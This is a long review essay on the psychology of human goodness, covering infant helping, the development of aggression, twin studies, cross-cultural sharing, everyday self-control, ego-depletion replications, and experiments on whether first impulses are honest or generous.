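In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (2006), Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested whether 24 children aged 18 months would help an adult they hardly knew. In one scene, he dropped a clothes-peg while hanging up washing and could not reach it. In another, he bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet with his arms full of magazines. Twenty-two of the children helped at least once, usually within seconds and before he had asked. They were less likely to pick up the peg when he threw it down on purpose, so they were responding to his need and not just playing a game of fetching. A year later, Warneken and Tomasello reported that 14-month-olds would also hand over objects that were out of reach, though they rarely managed harder kinds of help.

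*Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008) tested whether young children help in order to get rewards. The researchers gave some children a toy each time they helped, praised others, and gave a third group nothing. Afterwards, no child got anything for helping. The children who had received toys now helped less often than those who had received nothing, while praise made no reliable difference. The stronger evidence that children don't help only for rewards is that the group given nothing kept helping. The drop among children given toys is weaker evidence, because a child who has come to expect a toy may well stop helping when the toys stop, whatever his original motive.

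Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello (2012) looked at motive more directly in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*. Pupils widen when a person is aroused or concerned. Two-year-olds' pupils stayed wide when an adult needed help and did not get it, and they shrank about as much when somebody else helped as when the child did. A child who wanted thanks or credit should have been less satisfied when another person stepped in. Anyone's unfinished task may bother children, but the result counts against the idea that they help to please.

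Teaching may still play a part. Parents encourage toddlers to help and thank them for it. In *Explicit Scaffolding Increases Simple Helping in Younger Infants*, Audun Dahl and colleagues (2017) found that such encouragement made infants of 13 and 14 months help more but had no clear effect on slightly older ones. Encouragement may therefore get helping started, so it is safer to conclude that simple helping needs very little teaching than that it needs none.

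Toddlers also help more readily when they give up little by it. *Why help others?*, a review of research on rodents and young children, describes an experiment in which children aged two and a half could pull a lever that rewarded only themselves or one that rewarded another child as well. Most chose to reward both, whether or not the other child had done the same for them, but they gave up nothing by doing so. In *Toddlers' Prosocial Behavior*, Margarita Svetlova, Sara Nichols and Celia Brownell (2010) gave children more demanding tasks, such as helping an adult who was cold and needed a blanket. Children found it hardest to help when they had to give up something of their own, even at 30 months.

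These studies bear on the disagreement between Hutcheson and Freud. Freud dated the superego to about the age of five, so it can't explain why an 18-month-old picks up a clothes-peg for a stranger. Hutcheson's instinct to benevolence explains this helping better. Freud could still be right that guilt, and the restraint that depends on it, develop later and come from the parents.

### Learning not to hit

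Toddlers also hit, bite, kick and grab. The Canadian psychologist Richard Tremblay spent decades measuring how often. For *The Search for the Age of 'Onset' of Physical Aggression: Rousseau and Bandura Revisited* (1999), he and his colleagues questioned the mothers of several hundred 17-month-olds in Quebec, and about four in five said their child already used physical aggression. In a later study, Tremblay and colleagues (2004) followed 572 children from five months to three and a half years. About 28 per cent showed little or no physical aggression, 58 per cent showed a moderate amount that rose with age, and 14 per cent started higher and rose further.

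Physical aggression peaks in most children between the ages of two and four and then falls. Nagin and Tremblay (1999) tracked 1,037 boys from poor districts of Montreal from age six to 15 and found no group whose physical aggression started low and later became high. Most of the violent teenagers had been violent since they were small boys. Early brain injury or a lasting lack of guilt may partly explain why a few such children stay violent.

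Tremblay concluded that children learn not to be aggressive, and that they don't need bad examples to become aggressive in the first place. Many psychologists had assumed that they did. His conclusion counts against Rousseau's view that society made people cruel, and it supports Hirschi's assumption that the wish to offend needs no special explanation. It also concerns moral restraint more directly than the puppet shows do, because a two-year-old who grabs a toy and shoves its owner does gain by it.

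But a shove at that age may not be an attempt to hurt. In *Infants' Unprovoked Acts of Force toward Others*, Dahl (2016) found that much of the hitting and biting by infants in their second year was unprovoked and showed no sign of anger. Some of these infants may have been playing, or finding out what happens when they pull someone's hair. Tremblay's figures are therefore good evidence that not hitting is something children acquire, but they do little to show that children start out malicious.

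It is also hard to tell how much of the later decline in hitting is due to teaching. Between two and five, children learn to ask for what they want and get better at waiting for it. Both changes would reduce hitting even if no adult objected. But adults nearly always object, so there is no untaught group to compare.

### What twin studies can and cannot settle

Twin studies seem to offer a way to separate nature from teaching. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more closely in kindness than fraternal twins do, genes are probably part of the reason. If the correlation is *r*ᵢ for identical pairs and *r*f for fraternal pairs, a rough estimate of the share of differences due to genes is 2(*r*ᵢ − *r*f). The share due to the twins' common environment, such as their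 parents' general approach to raising them, is 2*r*f − *r*ᵢ. The rest comes from experiences that only one twin had and from measurement error.

In *Prosocial Behavior From Early to Middle Childhood*, Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin (2006) applied this kind of analysis to parents' ratings of several thousand pairs of British twins. At age two, genes accounted for about 32 per cent of the differences in prosocial behaviour, and the shared environment for 47 per cent. Using the formulas above, these estimates correspond to correlations of about 0.79 for identical twins and 0.63 for fraternal twins. By age seven, genes accounted for 61 per cent of the differences and the shared environment for 3 per cent. Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman (2002) combined 51 twin and adoption studies of antisocial behaviour. They attributed about 41 per cent of the differences to genes, 16 per cent to the shared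 environment and 43 per cent to experiences that siblings do not share.

These figures explain why children differ from one another, not why most of them behave well, so the 3 per cent doesn't prove that parents hardly matter. If every family in a country taught its children equally well not to hit, the teaching would account for none of the differences between children, even if every child would hit others without it. A trait can also have a high genetic share and still be taught, because some children may be genetically quicker to learn what all of them are taught. The ratings are another weakness, since one parent usually rates both twins and may exaggerate how alike identical twins are.

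Twin studies are good evidence that differences in kindness are not mainly due to upbringing, but they do not test whether children need any upbringing to become kind. Comparing societies that teach children different things comes closer to testing that.

### When sharing has a price

Bailey House and colleagues (2013), in *Ontogeny of Prosocial Behavior across Diverse Societies*, tested 326 children aged 3 to 14 in six societies, including Los Angeles, villages in Fiji, and a group of hunter-gatherers in the Central African Republic. In one game, a child could take a reward alone or take the same reward and let another child have one too. In the other, the child could keep two rewards or give one of them to another child.

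When children could share without giving anything up, they did so more often as they grew older, and this pattern was much the same in every society. When sharing meant giving something up, young children behaved similarly across societies, but their choices began to diverge in middle childhood. Older children moved towards the choices that adults in their own society made in the same game. Maturation alone would not explain why children's choices diverged in line with those of local adults.

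Children know that they should share equally before they tend to do it. In *I Should but I Won't*, Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris (2013) gave stickers to American children between three and eight. Even the youngest said that they and other children should share equally with another child. But they kept most of the stickers, and when asked beforehand, they predicted that they would. Children didn't tend to give away half until they were about seven or eight.

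In *Universal Norm Psychology Leads to Societal Diversity in Prosocial Behaviour and Development*, a later study of eight societies, House and colleagues (2020) found that children's choices about whether to give something up for others increasingly followed what adults in their own society considered right. The researchers also showed children a video in which an adult described one of the choices as right or wrong, and children became more responsive to such messages in middle childhood. They interpret the results to mean that children everywhere develop a readiness to learn norms, but the norms they learn differ. This is close to Wilson's claim that people are born with certain dispositions but not with rules. It is less comforting than he made it sound, because a child who readily learns to share with strangers might as readily learn to disregard them.

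On present evidence, concern for people in difficulty and a willingness to help when it requires little sacrifice appear by the middle of the second year and need little teaching. A preference for helpers may appear earlier, but nobody has yet shown this reliably. Children also grab and hit without being taught. They acquire restraint over several years, and how much they will give up for someone outside the family depends a good deal on where they grow up. These findings fit Hume's distinction between natural kindness and learned respect for property fairly well.

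## How do people resist everyday temptations?

Xunzi described a hungry man who sees food but waits for his elders to eat first, and he assumed that this takes effort. Psychologists have since measured how often adults try to resist their appetites and how often they succeed. Their results bear on whether people are good by default, in the sense that behaving well takes no effort.

### A week of desires

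In *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) used experience sampling, which means asking people at random moments what they are feeling or doing. This gives a better count than a questionnaire at the end of the week, because people forget most passing urges. For a week, 205 adults in and around the German city of Würzburg, nearly three-quarters of them students, carried a device that went off seven times a day. Each time, they noted whether they had wanted anything in the past half hour and how strongly, from 0 to 7 ("irresistible"). They also noted whether they had tried to resist it, whether they had acted on it, and how far it conflicted with their other goals.

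The participants reported 7,827 desires. About 28 per cent were for food, 10 per cent for sleep, 5 per cent for sex and 3 per cent for alcohol. Just over half conflicted with nothing, as when a person wants a sandwich and has no reason not to eat it. Participants tried to resist 42 per cent of their desires. They acted on 17 per cent of the desires they tried to resist and 70 per cent of the rest. Resistance worked less well against strong desires, but when participants tried to resist desires they rated irresistible, they still succeeded about three times in four.

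The gap between 70 and 17 per cent probably overstates the effect of willpower. Participants who had just given in to a desire may have been reluctant to recall trying to resist it, and others may have given in after they answered. Participants also chose which desires to resist, and may have picked the ones they thought they could overcome.

Participants were also better at resisting desires in company, giving in to 18 per cent of the desires they tried to resist, compared with 26 per cent when they were alone. But they were less likely to try to resist if someone nearby was already doing what they wanted to do (28 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent otherwise).

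Anger hardly appears in these data. The researchers' list of desires had no category for it, and participants wrote in a wish to be aggressive only eight times. This is probably an undercount, because people had to think of the answer themselves and may have been reluctant to admit it.

Most of the temptations were also not moral ones. A man who refuses a second helping to watch his weight is being prudent, and nobody else would suffer if he ate it. A larger study, *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts*, collected 41,461 reports and found a self-control conflict in about a third of them. Usually people struggled to start something, such as studying, or to keep at it. Only 7 per cent of all reports involved resisting a temptation. The threatened goal was health in more than half of these cases and a social goal in 8 per cent, or roughly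 240 reports.

People may report few desires to wrong others because most of them seldom have any. A woman who never thinks of taking the coat on the next chair has no desire to report, and she refrains without effort. Alternatively, people may have such desires but hide them from researchers. Experience sampling cannot distinguish between these explanations, although concealment seems unlikely to account for so few reports.

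When a moral temptation does arise, self-control seems to help people resist it. *Moral disciplining* (Fitouchi, André and Baumard, 2022) reviews studies in which strong sexual desire predicted infidelity among people with low self-control but not among those with high self-control. Other studies link low self-control to retaliation and, as Gottfredson and Hirschi's theory predicts, to crime.

### Fewer temptations, not more victories

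Hofmann's participants also filled in a questionnaire on trait self-control, a person's general tendency to keep impulses in check. High scorers had weaker desires that conflicted less with their other goals. At the same level of conflict, people who scored well above average resisted about 35 per cent of their desires, while those who scored well below average resisted about 42 per cent. When high scorers did resist, they were no more likely to succeed than low scorers.

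People with high self-control also had less troublesome desires by outside ratings. Hofmann and colleagues asked 69 other people to rate how problematic each kind of desire would be for an average person, because people with high self-control might have worried less about the same desires. The correlation was only −0.20, so trait self-control accounted for about 4 per cent of the differences between people in how troublesome their desires were.

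The researchers think this is because people with good self-control rely on habit and avoid tempting situations. Someone who always runs before breakfast does not have to decide to run each morning, and someone who keeps no biscuits in the house has none to resist at midnight. The effort comes earlier, while forming the habit or walking past the biscuits in the shop. A man can similarly avoid an affair by declining to have drinks alone with a colleague he finds attractive. Staying faithful takes little effort that evening, but he had to foresee the danger and be free to stay away.

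This account is plausible, but the study did not record habits or avoided situations. The researchers inferred them from the lack of conflict. Some people may just have weaker appetites. They would feel less conflict and would also score well on the questionnaire, since a person who is rarely tempted could honestly agree with its statement "I am good at resisting temptation".

Wenzel (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, cites an experiment in which people with higher self-control ate more unhealthy snacks after a task that required self-control. This may be because they normally avoid temptation and are out of practice at resisting it, but one experiment is weak evidence. If this explanation is right, Xunzi was partly wrong about adults, because much good conduct takes little effort at the time, even if it took effort to establish.

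### Does willpower run out?

In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that all acts of self-control draw on one limited supply of energy, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. They called this effect ego depletion. In their best-known experiment, hungry students sat in front of fresh chocolate biscuits and a bowl of radishes. Students who had to eat only the radishes later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about eight minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for those who had been free to eat the biscuits.

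In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister recalls getting the idea of ego depletion from older research. Navy personnel watching sonar screens could not stay attentive indefinitely, even though missing an enemy submarine might kill them, and people who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time did badly at both.

The theory implied, worryingly, that people might be honest only until they got tired. Mead, Baumeister and colleagues tested this in *Too Tired to Tell the Truth* (2009). In their first experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *The Down Side of Self-Control*, 84 undergraduates wrote a short essay, half of them without using the letters A or N. The students with this restriction later exaggerated their performance on another task more than the rest did, to earn more money. Gino, Schweitzer and colleagues reported similar results from four more studies in *Unable to resist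 temptation* (2011). They thought depleted people cheated more because they were less likely to notice that a moral question was at stake.

Then large replications began to fail. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same short computer task and found practically no effect. Baumeister complains that the organisers rejected every procedure he suggested because they wanted something quick, and then shortened the one they chose. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource*, the organisers cautioned that one failure could not settle the matter, because different tasks may depend on different mechanisms. Twelve laboratories then tried another pair of tasks, and *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020) reported a small effect, *d* = 0.10. This means that the averages of the two groups differed by a tenth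 of a standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary.

The most damaging result for ego depletion came from Kathleen Vohs, who had worked on the idea with Baumeister for years, and her colleagues. Experts in the field proposed the procedures, so it is hard to blame the result on the choice of tasks. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. Some participants crossed out the letter "e" in a text under easy or difficult rules and then worked on unsolvable puzzles. Others wrote a story with or without awkward restrictions and then answered questions that required careful thought. The effect was *d* = 0.06, which was not statistically significant. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than a randomly chosen rested one about 52 per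 cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if depletion had no effect.

The researchers had excluded 30 per cent of the participants under rules they had fixed in advance. With everyone included, the effect was statistically significant but only 0.08. Baumeister, apparently referring to this study, calls the results perfectly mixed. He says that an editor had the researchers bury the favourable analysis in a supplement, but their abstract reports it.

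More recent evidence is more favourable to the theory. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, suspected that the tasks in earlier studies had been too easy and too short. They tested 2,078 people in 14 samples, some of whom spent 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding task in which they had to look away from a flash. Participants then had to press a key for some signals and hold back for others. Those who had done the demanding task did worse, by 0.31 to 0.35 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had done the demanding task would do worse about 59 per cent of the time.

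Baumeister thinks this should settle the case. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, whose own laboratory had failed to find the effect, accepts the result but argues in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* that half an hour of hard mental work makes people tired, as fatigue researchers have known for a century. He thinks tired people become less willing to make an effort rather than less able to. Baumeister now largely agrees that they are still able to. Depleted people perform well if the reward is good enough, so he thinks they are conserving energy rather than running out of it.

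Researchers still disagree about the thousand or so older studies, most of which used tasks lasting a few minutes. Baumeister argues that they cannot be flukes, because luck would have produced as many results in the opposite direction. But selective publication could explain the lack of such results, because a researcher who expected depletion and found the reverse would probably have blamed the procedure and left the data unpublished. Inzlicht is right that each of the old claims needs a new test with a longer task.

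That includes the claim about cheating. Writing an essay without two letters of the alphabet is the kind of brief task that failed in the large replications, and the key-pressing task in the 2025 study gave participants no chance to cheat. So there is currently good evidence that long mental effort makes people more careless, but not that it makes them dishonest. Both men cite a finding that is perhaps the closest to a moral example. Medical workers clean their hands less often at the end of a 12-hour shift, which can harm patients. But the end of a shift may also be busier, so tiredness may not be the only cause.

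Hofmann's data seemed to show depletion in daily life as well. Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012) compared different kinds of desire in the same sample. The University of Chicago's *Study finds lure of entertainment, work hard for people to resist* reports that people who had resisted more often and more recently were less successful the next time. This could be due to fatigue, or it could be that people both resist more and fail more on days full of temptation.

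### Why condemn harmless pleasures?

Christians in the Middle Ages counted gluttony as a deadly sin, although it is harder to see why anyone would think eating too much is wrong than why it may be unwise. Gluttony included eating too eagerly or craving food that was too tasty. Medieval Christians also warned married couples against too much sex. According to Fitouchi and colleagues, similar rules about food, sex, drink, dress and idleness occur together in religious traditions that cover almost 80 per cent of the world's population.

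The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others explained these rules by a separate moral sense of purity, which grew out of disgust at sources of disease. Fitouchi and colleagues object that the supporting experiments used disgusting stories, such as one about a man masturbating in a chicken carcass, whereas preachers have mostly worried about pleasures that people find attractive. Food that tempts people to gluttony is almost by definition not disgusting. Large replications also found that making people feel disgusted does not make them condemn others more harshly.

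According to the theory of moral disciplining, people condemn indulgence because they think it weakens the self-control that cooperation needs. Cheating often brings an immediate gain, while the benefits of a good reputation come later. Suppose a trader can gain £10 today by cheating, but keeping his good name would bring him £1 every week, starting next week. If he values each week's income at 95 per cent of the previous week's, his good name is worth 0.95/(1 − 0.95), or £19, so he gains more by staying honest. If he values it at 90 per cent, his good name is worth only £9, and he will cheat. Patience therefore makes a person a safer partner, even if his motive is entirely selfish.

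The theory also holds that people understand this and have ideas about what destroys patience. They see that drink makes people impulsive for an evening, and they suspect that years of indulgence leave people unable to control their appetites. They also believe that fasting, prayer and hard work build self-control. The theory does not require these beliefs to be true. It holds that because of them, drunkenness and gluttony seem to threaten everyone who relies on the drunkard or the glutton, and people condemn them for the same reason they condemn cheating.

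Participants who read about a man who watched more pornography, drank more alcohol or ate more fatty food over several months judged that his self-control had declined. This is some evidence that people disapprove of such indulgence because they think it weakens self-control. But the disapproval may come first, since people who already disapprove of such a man may think worse of him in every respect, including his willpower.

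A meta-analysis of economic games, in which players choose between keeping money and benefiting others, found no association between self-control and cooperation, which suggests that self-control may not matter much for cooperation. Fitouchi and colleagues reply that the average may hide opposite tendencies, because generous people may need self-control to be selfish, while selfish people need it to share. They add that the games may be a poor guide to real life. Among Brazilian fishermen who shared a lake, impulsive fishermen cooperated as much as the others in a game but were more likely to take advantage of them when fishing. This reply is reasonable, though it rests partly on evidence from a single community.

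Other researchers think that many puritanical rules serve the people who impose them. Men may demand modesty from women to be sure that their children are their own, and people in faithful marriages may want to discourage promiscuity around them. Proponents of the self-control theory accept that these interests shape sexual rules, but reply that such interests cannot explain why people condemned gluttony or idleness, and that puritanical societies condemned male lust too. This reply seems incomplete on female dress. If people fear that men will lose control of themselves, the theory explains why they want to remove the temptation, but not why women should have to bear the burden of men's weakness.

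Twenty-eight commentaries appeared with the article. Fitouchi, André and Baumard noted in *The puritanical moral contract* (2023) that the commentators questioned the notion of purity, the link between morality and cooperation, and how much beliefs about self-control affect moral judgement. The last objection matters most, because the theory needs those beliefs to explain why people see a harmless pleasure as a social threat.

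The Würzburg data offer some evidence on whether the beliefs are correct. Among people who had drunk heavily, resisting a desire reduced the chance of acting on it only from 66 to 55 per cent, while people who had drunk a little or a moderate amount resisted about as well as the sober. Participants were sober about 92 per cent of the time, so the figure for heavy drinking comes from few cases, but the results support disapproving of drunkenness rather than of all drinking. People with good self-control also seem to keep temptations out of sight, and banning taverns or immodest clothes does something similar. But they acted on their desires about as often as everyone else did, so a life with plenty of pleasure is not in itself a sign of a weak will.

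## Is the first impulse honest and generous, or selfish?

The people in Würzburg reported almost no desires to wrong anyone, but they may have hidden some. An experiment can look for hidden desires by giving everyone the same chance to cheat and checking for signs of a struggle in those who don't take it. If they have to fight a wish to cheat, they should take longer to tell the truth than when they have no chance to lie, but if honesty is their effortless default, they should be just as quick.

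### Will and Grace

Greene and Paxton (2009) named two possible explanations for honesty in *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*. Under the "Will" hypothesis, honest people feel tempted to be dishonest but resist. Under the "Grace" hypothesis, they don't feel tempted.

Participants lay in a brain scanner and tried to predict computerised coin flips, winning between $3 and $7 if they were right and losing the same amount if wrong. For 70 of the flips they recorded each prediction in advance, so they could not cheat. For another 70 they predicted silently and said afterwards whether they had been right. To make the silent predictions seem innocent, the researchers said the study was about paranormal powers and that people might predict the future better in private.

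Nobody can tell whether a single report is a lie, but a high success rate over many coin flips is strong evidence of cheating. An honest person has a one in two chance of being right on each flip. The chance of getting at least seven out of ten right is 176/1,024, or about 17 per cent, so that score is no evidence of cheating. But the chance of getting at least 49 out of 70 right, the same rate, is only about 1 in 1,800. Greene and Paxton classed 14 of their 35 participants as dishonest because they reported being right at least 69 per cent of the time. On average, these 14 claimed 84 per cent. Honest guesses are wrong about half the time, so they must have lied on roughly two-thirds of the flips they lost ((84 − 50)/50 = 0.68). The 14 lowest scorers averaged 52 per cent and formed the honest group.

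Honest participants took 556 milliseconds on average to admit a loss they could have denied, and 580 milliseconds to report one that was already on record. Dishonest participants took 800 milliseconds to admit a loss they could have denied, and 611 to report one on record. When dishonest participants admitted a loss they could have denied, brain scans also showed extra activity in regions associated with cognitive control, the effortful mental processes that override a first impulse. The scans showed no extra activity in the honest group, even with a looser statistical threshold for those regions.

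All 14 honest participants said afterwards that they had known they could cheat. When the researchers described the experiment to 50 people in Harvard Square, 34 expected, contrary to the result, that anyone who didn't cheat would have to resist temptation much of the time.

With only 14 people in the honest group, the researchers could easily have missed a small effort. But the two groups differed reliably, so the honest participants at least struggled less than the cheats. A more serious problem is that the researchers had invited back people who seemed to cheat in earlier trials, to get enough cheats. Nine of the 14 dishonest participants had done the task before, compared with three of the honest ones, so the groups differed in experience as well as honesty. Greene and Paxton replied that brain activity predicted how much people cheated among both newcomers and returning participants.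 However, they had built their statistical model from 20 measurements on 35 people and had not tested it on anyone new, so some of its success was probably luck.

Greene and Paxton also acknowledged that honest participants might have felt tempted early on and put the temptation aside. Someone who decides in the first minute not to cheat, like someone who keeps no biscuits in the house, may need no willpower later. The cheats, for their part, may have hesitated only because they were deciding, flip by flip, whether to lie, and not because they were resisting temptation. Greene and Paxton thought this might be the simplest explanation.

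In *Cognitive control in honesty and dishonesty under different conflict scenarios*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2024) asked people which side of a square contained more red dots, when a false answer could pay. Honest participants took longer than dishonest ones when the right answer was unclear, which the researchers attributed to a greater need for cognitive control. But a person who wants to give the right answer will also spend longer looking at the dots.

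### When cheats tell the truth

The coin task cannot show which reports are lies, so Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020) used a spot-the-difference puzzle in *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters*. They told 40 people that every pair of pictures had three differences, and paid them 5, 20 or 40 cents each time they said they had found all three. But 72 of the 144 ordinary pairs had only one or two differences, so anyone who claimed to find three in those was either lying or mistaken. Someone who always lied could earn about €35, compared with €7.50 for someone who never did.

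Participants cheated on 26 per cent of these chances on average, but the median was only 14 per cent, because a few people cheated a great deal. The left inferior frontal gyrus, a region associated with stopping a response, was more active when frequent cheats told the truth and when usually honest people cheated. Speer and colleagues concluded that people have different "moral defaults" and need cognitive control to depart from their own. If so, the Grace hypothesis would hold for honest people and the Will hypothesis for cheats.

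The evidence in that study is weaker than its conclusion suggests. Seven of the 40 participants cheated only once or twice, so the researchers had very little data on what happens in the brain when the most honest people cheat. They identified the control regions using a lenient statistical threshold and did not correct for the thousands of places in the brain where a difference could appear by chance. They checked their predictions on trials they had set aside, but they had already used those trials to choose the regions, so the check was not fully independent.

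Inferring a mental process from brain activity is also risky, because most regions take part in many processes. Suppose a region is active in 80 per cent of tasks that need self-control and 40 per cent of tasks that don't. If we initially thought self-control was as likely as not, seeing the region active should raise our confidence only from 50 per cent to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67 per cent. Habitual cheats in the picture task answered "yes" nearly every time, so "no" was unusual for them, and people often need control to give an unusual answer even when no moral question is involved. This explains the result less well for honest participants, who would have said "yes" to about half of the pairs.

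The same researchers tried to address this problem in *Cognitive control promotes either honesty or dishonesty, depending on one's moral default* (Speer, Smidts and Boksem, 2021). They recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) while people did a Stroop task, which involves naming the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. Reading the word is automatic, so naming the ink takes control. The pattern of activity from this task helped the researchers estimate who would lie, and when, in a separate cheating task. It was again associated with honesty in people who usually cheated and with cheating in people who were usually honest. This is better evidence that the activity reflects control, although it comes from the same team.

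*Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty* (Abe, 2020) asked whether the brain uses the same process to override a good default as a bad one. Apparently it does not. *Different neural mechanisms underlie non-habitual honesty and non-habitual cheating* (Speer, Smidts and Boksem, 2021) found different patterns of activity in the inferior frontal gyrus in the two cases.

If people need control to depart from their default, weakening control should make cheats cheat more and honest people cheat less. Speer, Martinovici and colleagues (2023), in *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences*, tested this by putting people under stress. They first measured how much each of 120 students cheated in the first half of the picture task. Some students then had to alternate between holding a hand in ice-cold water and counting backwards from 2043 in steps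 of 17 while an unsympathetic experimenter corrected them. The others used lukewarm water and counted to 25.

Among students who had cheated often, those under stress cheated more in the second half of the task than those in the lukewarm group. Very honest students became slightly more honest under stress. Because the researchers assigned the stress at random, this is stronger evidence about cause than a scan. But stress may also make people want rewards more, which would explain the increase in cheating without any loss of control. The small change among the very honest students is better evidence for the theory.

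### Are people more generous when they decide quickly?

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that they become more selfish on reflection. They used the public goods game, in which each player gains by keeping money but the group gains most if everyone contributes. Some players had to decide within ten seconds and others had to wait at least that long. Those who decided quickly gave more.

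Many players missed the deadline, and the 2012 analysis left them out, which can make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose a third of people naturally decide within ten seconds and give 30p out of 40p, while the rest take longer and give 21p. Time pressure has no effect on anyone. In the group that has to wait, the analysis includes everyone, and the average is 24p. In the hurried group, only the quick deciders meet the deadline, and they average 30p. The 6p difference, 15 per cent of the money, comes entirely from leaving out the slower players.

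Selection bias seems to largely explain why hurried players appeared more generous. In *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017), 21 laboratories repeated one of the original experiments, using a protocol Rand had checked. About two-thirds of the hurried players missed the deadline. With those players excluded, the hurried group gave about 10 percentage points more than those who had to wait, compared with 15 in the original. With everyone included, the difference vanished (−0.4 points). Bouwmeester and colleagues concluded that the results were consistent with selection bias and no effect of time pressure.

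Counting everyone also has a weakness. If time pressure does make people generous, including players who ignored the deadline will dilute the effect, because they did not really decide under pressure. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, therefore tried to make people keep to the time limits. They let 935 British participants practise with the on-screen slider first, and warned them that anyone who answered outside the time limit would earn nothing from the game. Most participants kept to the limits, and those who had to hurry gave more. According to Isler and colleagues, this was the first positive result from researchers unconnected with the original team. None of the 12 earlier independent studies in Rand's 2016 meta-analysis had found one.

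Their experiment is the best evidence for generous impulses, but it compared hurried people with people who had to wait and think carefully. The difference between the groups could mean that haste makes people more generous, or that an instruction to think carefully makes them look for the profitable answer. A group with no instructions about time would have helped separate these explanations.

Later pooled results give less support to the idea that people's first impulse is to cooperate. *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) combined 82 experiments with about 29,000 participants and found a small positive effect of intuition on cooperation. But the effect depended on six experiments that had encouraged people to rely on emotion rather than reason, and without those six there was no reliable effect. Participants who are told to follow their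 feelings may also guess that they are supposed to be kind.

Rand and his colleagues explain the generous impulse as a learned habit rather than an inborn one. Under their social heuristics hypothesis, people learn in daily life that cooperation usually benefits them, because they will meet the same colleagues and neighbours again. They carry this habit into the laboratory, where they play once with strangers and generosity earns them nothing. Some of them notice the difference when they have time to think. The theory predicts that people who have rarely benefited from cooperation will have no generous impulse.

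This is a reasonable explanation of why a generous impulse might exist, though the experimental evidence that it does is less convincing. If the explanation is right, quick generosity is effortless but taught, and the habit began in self-interest, like the habitual honesty that Robert Frank described. In *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, Cone and Rand (2014) cited earlier evidence that time pressure has a weaker effect on people who have played many laboratory games, which fits the idea that they have learned that selfishness earns more there. But in their own experiment, time pressure increased giving only when they described the game as a competition. It had no effect in the standard version, which had produced the original claim.

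### Does honesty take time?

Research on lying under time pressure has followed a similar course. Shalvi and colleagues (2012) had people roll a die under a cup and paid them according to the number they reported. Those who had to answer quickly reported higher numbers, so the researchers concluded that people's first impulse is to lie when it pays. Foerster, Pfister and colleagues (2013) ran a modified version and argued the opposite in *Honesty saves time (and justifications)*. Shalvi and colleagues replied in *Honesty requires time* that so many changes made the studies hard to compare, but they accepted that the immediate response might be honest in some settings. Van der Cruyssen and colleagues (2020) later repeated the original experiment twice, with their methods fixed in advance, and did not find the effect.

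Other researchers have kept people's minds busy instead of hurrying them. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* describes three experiments in which participants reported die rolls while remembering strings of up to 11 letters, and concludes that the extra load made people more honest. The shaky ego-depletion studies of cheating had suggested the opposite.

The first impulse may depend on who would be harmed. A 2019 meta-analysis by Nils Köbis and colleagues found that people who relied on intuition lied more when the loss fell on something abstract, such as a research budget, but not when it fell on a particular person. This suggests that immediate sympathy for a victim can offset an immediate desire for gain, which fits Mencius's view of human nature.

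*Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 764 people in China, again with methods fixed in advance. Participants rolled dice on their phones and earned more for a higher first roll. Some believed their earnings would come out of another player's share. About 27 per cent of hurried participants cheated, compared with 25 per cent of those who could take their time, which is not a reliable difference. The effect of hurrying did not depend on who would lose the money. People cheated more when they thought another player would lose by it (30 per cent, compared with 22), possibly because they saw the game as a contest.

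The time pressure in this experiment was mild. Hurried participants had 13 seconds and used about ten, while the others used about 14. Ten seconds is plenty of time to think of a lie. Some participants may also have suspected, correctly, that the software was recording their real rolls. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect of moderate haste, but weaker evidence about what people do when they have no time to think.

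### How much depends on the person?

If some people's first impulse is honest and other people's is not, haste could affect both groups and still have an average effect close to zero. Yin and Zhang (2025), in *Intuition or Deliberation?*, looked for this pattern in 80 Chinese adolescents, selected from several hundred for being unusually honest or unusually dishonest on a questionnaire and a dice task. They did the picture task, answering either within 1.2 seconds or after at least three. Haste made the honest group more honest and the dishonest group less honest when nobody else would lose by a lie, but it made both groups more honest when somebody would.

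The first result fits the idea of moral defaults. The second conflicts with what Cheng and colleagues found in a much larger sample, so it needs to be replicated. Yin and Zhang also chose people from the two extremes, which makes personality look more important than it would in an ordinary group. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with participants who cared most about being moral cheating more when hurried. But they had not planned that analysis, and the statistical evidence for it was weak.

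Nobody yet knows what makes a person honest by default. Abe describes earlier research in which people whose brains responded weakly to the prospect of money tended to be honest without effort, while honest people with stronger responses had to exert control. Hofmann similarly found that people with good self-control have weaker troublesome desires. Some effortless honesty may therefore reflect a mild interest in money rather than a strong concern for others. Someone honest for that reason could be less scrupulous about something he wanted more.

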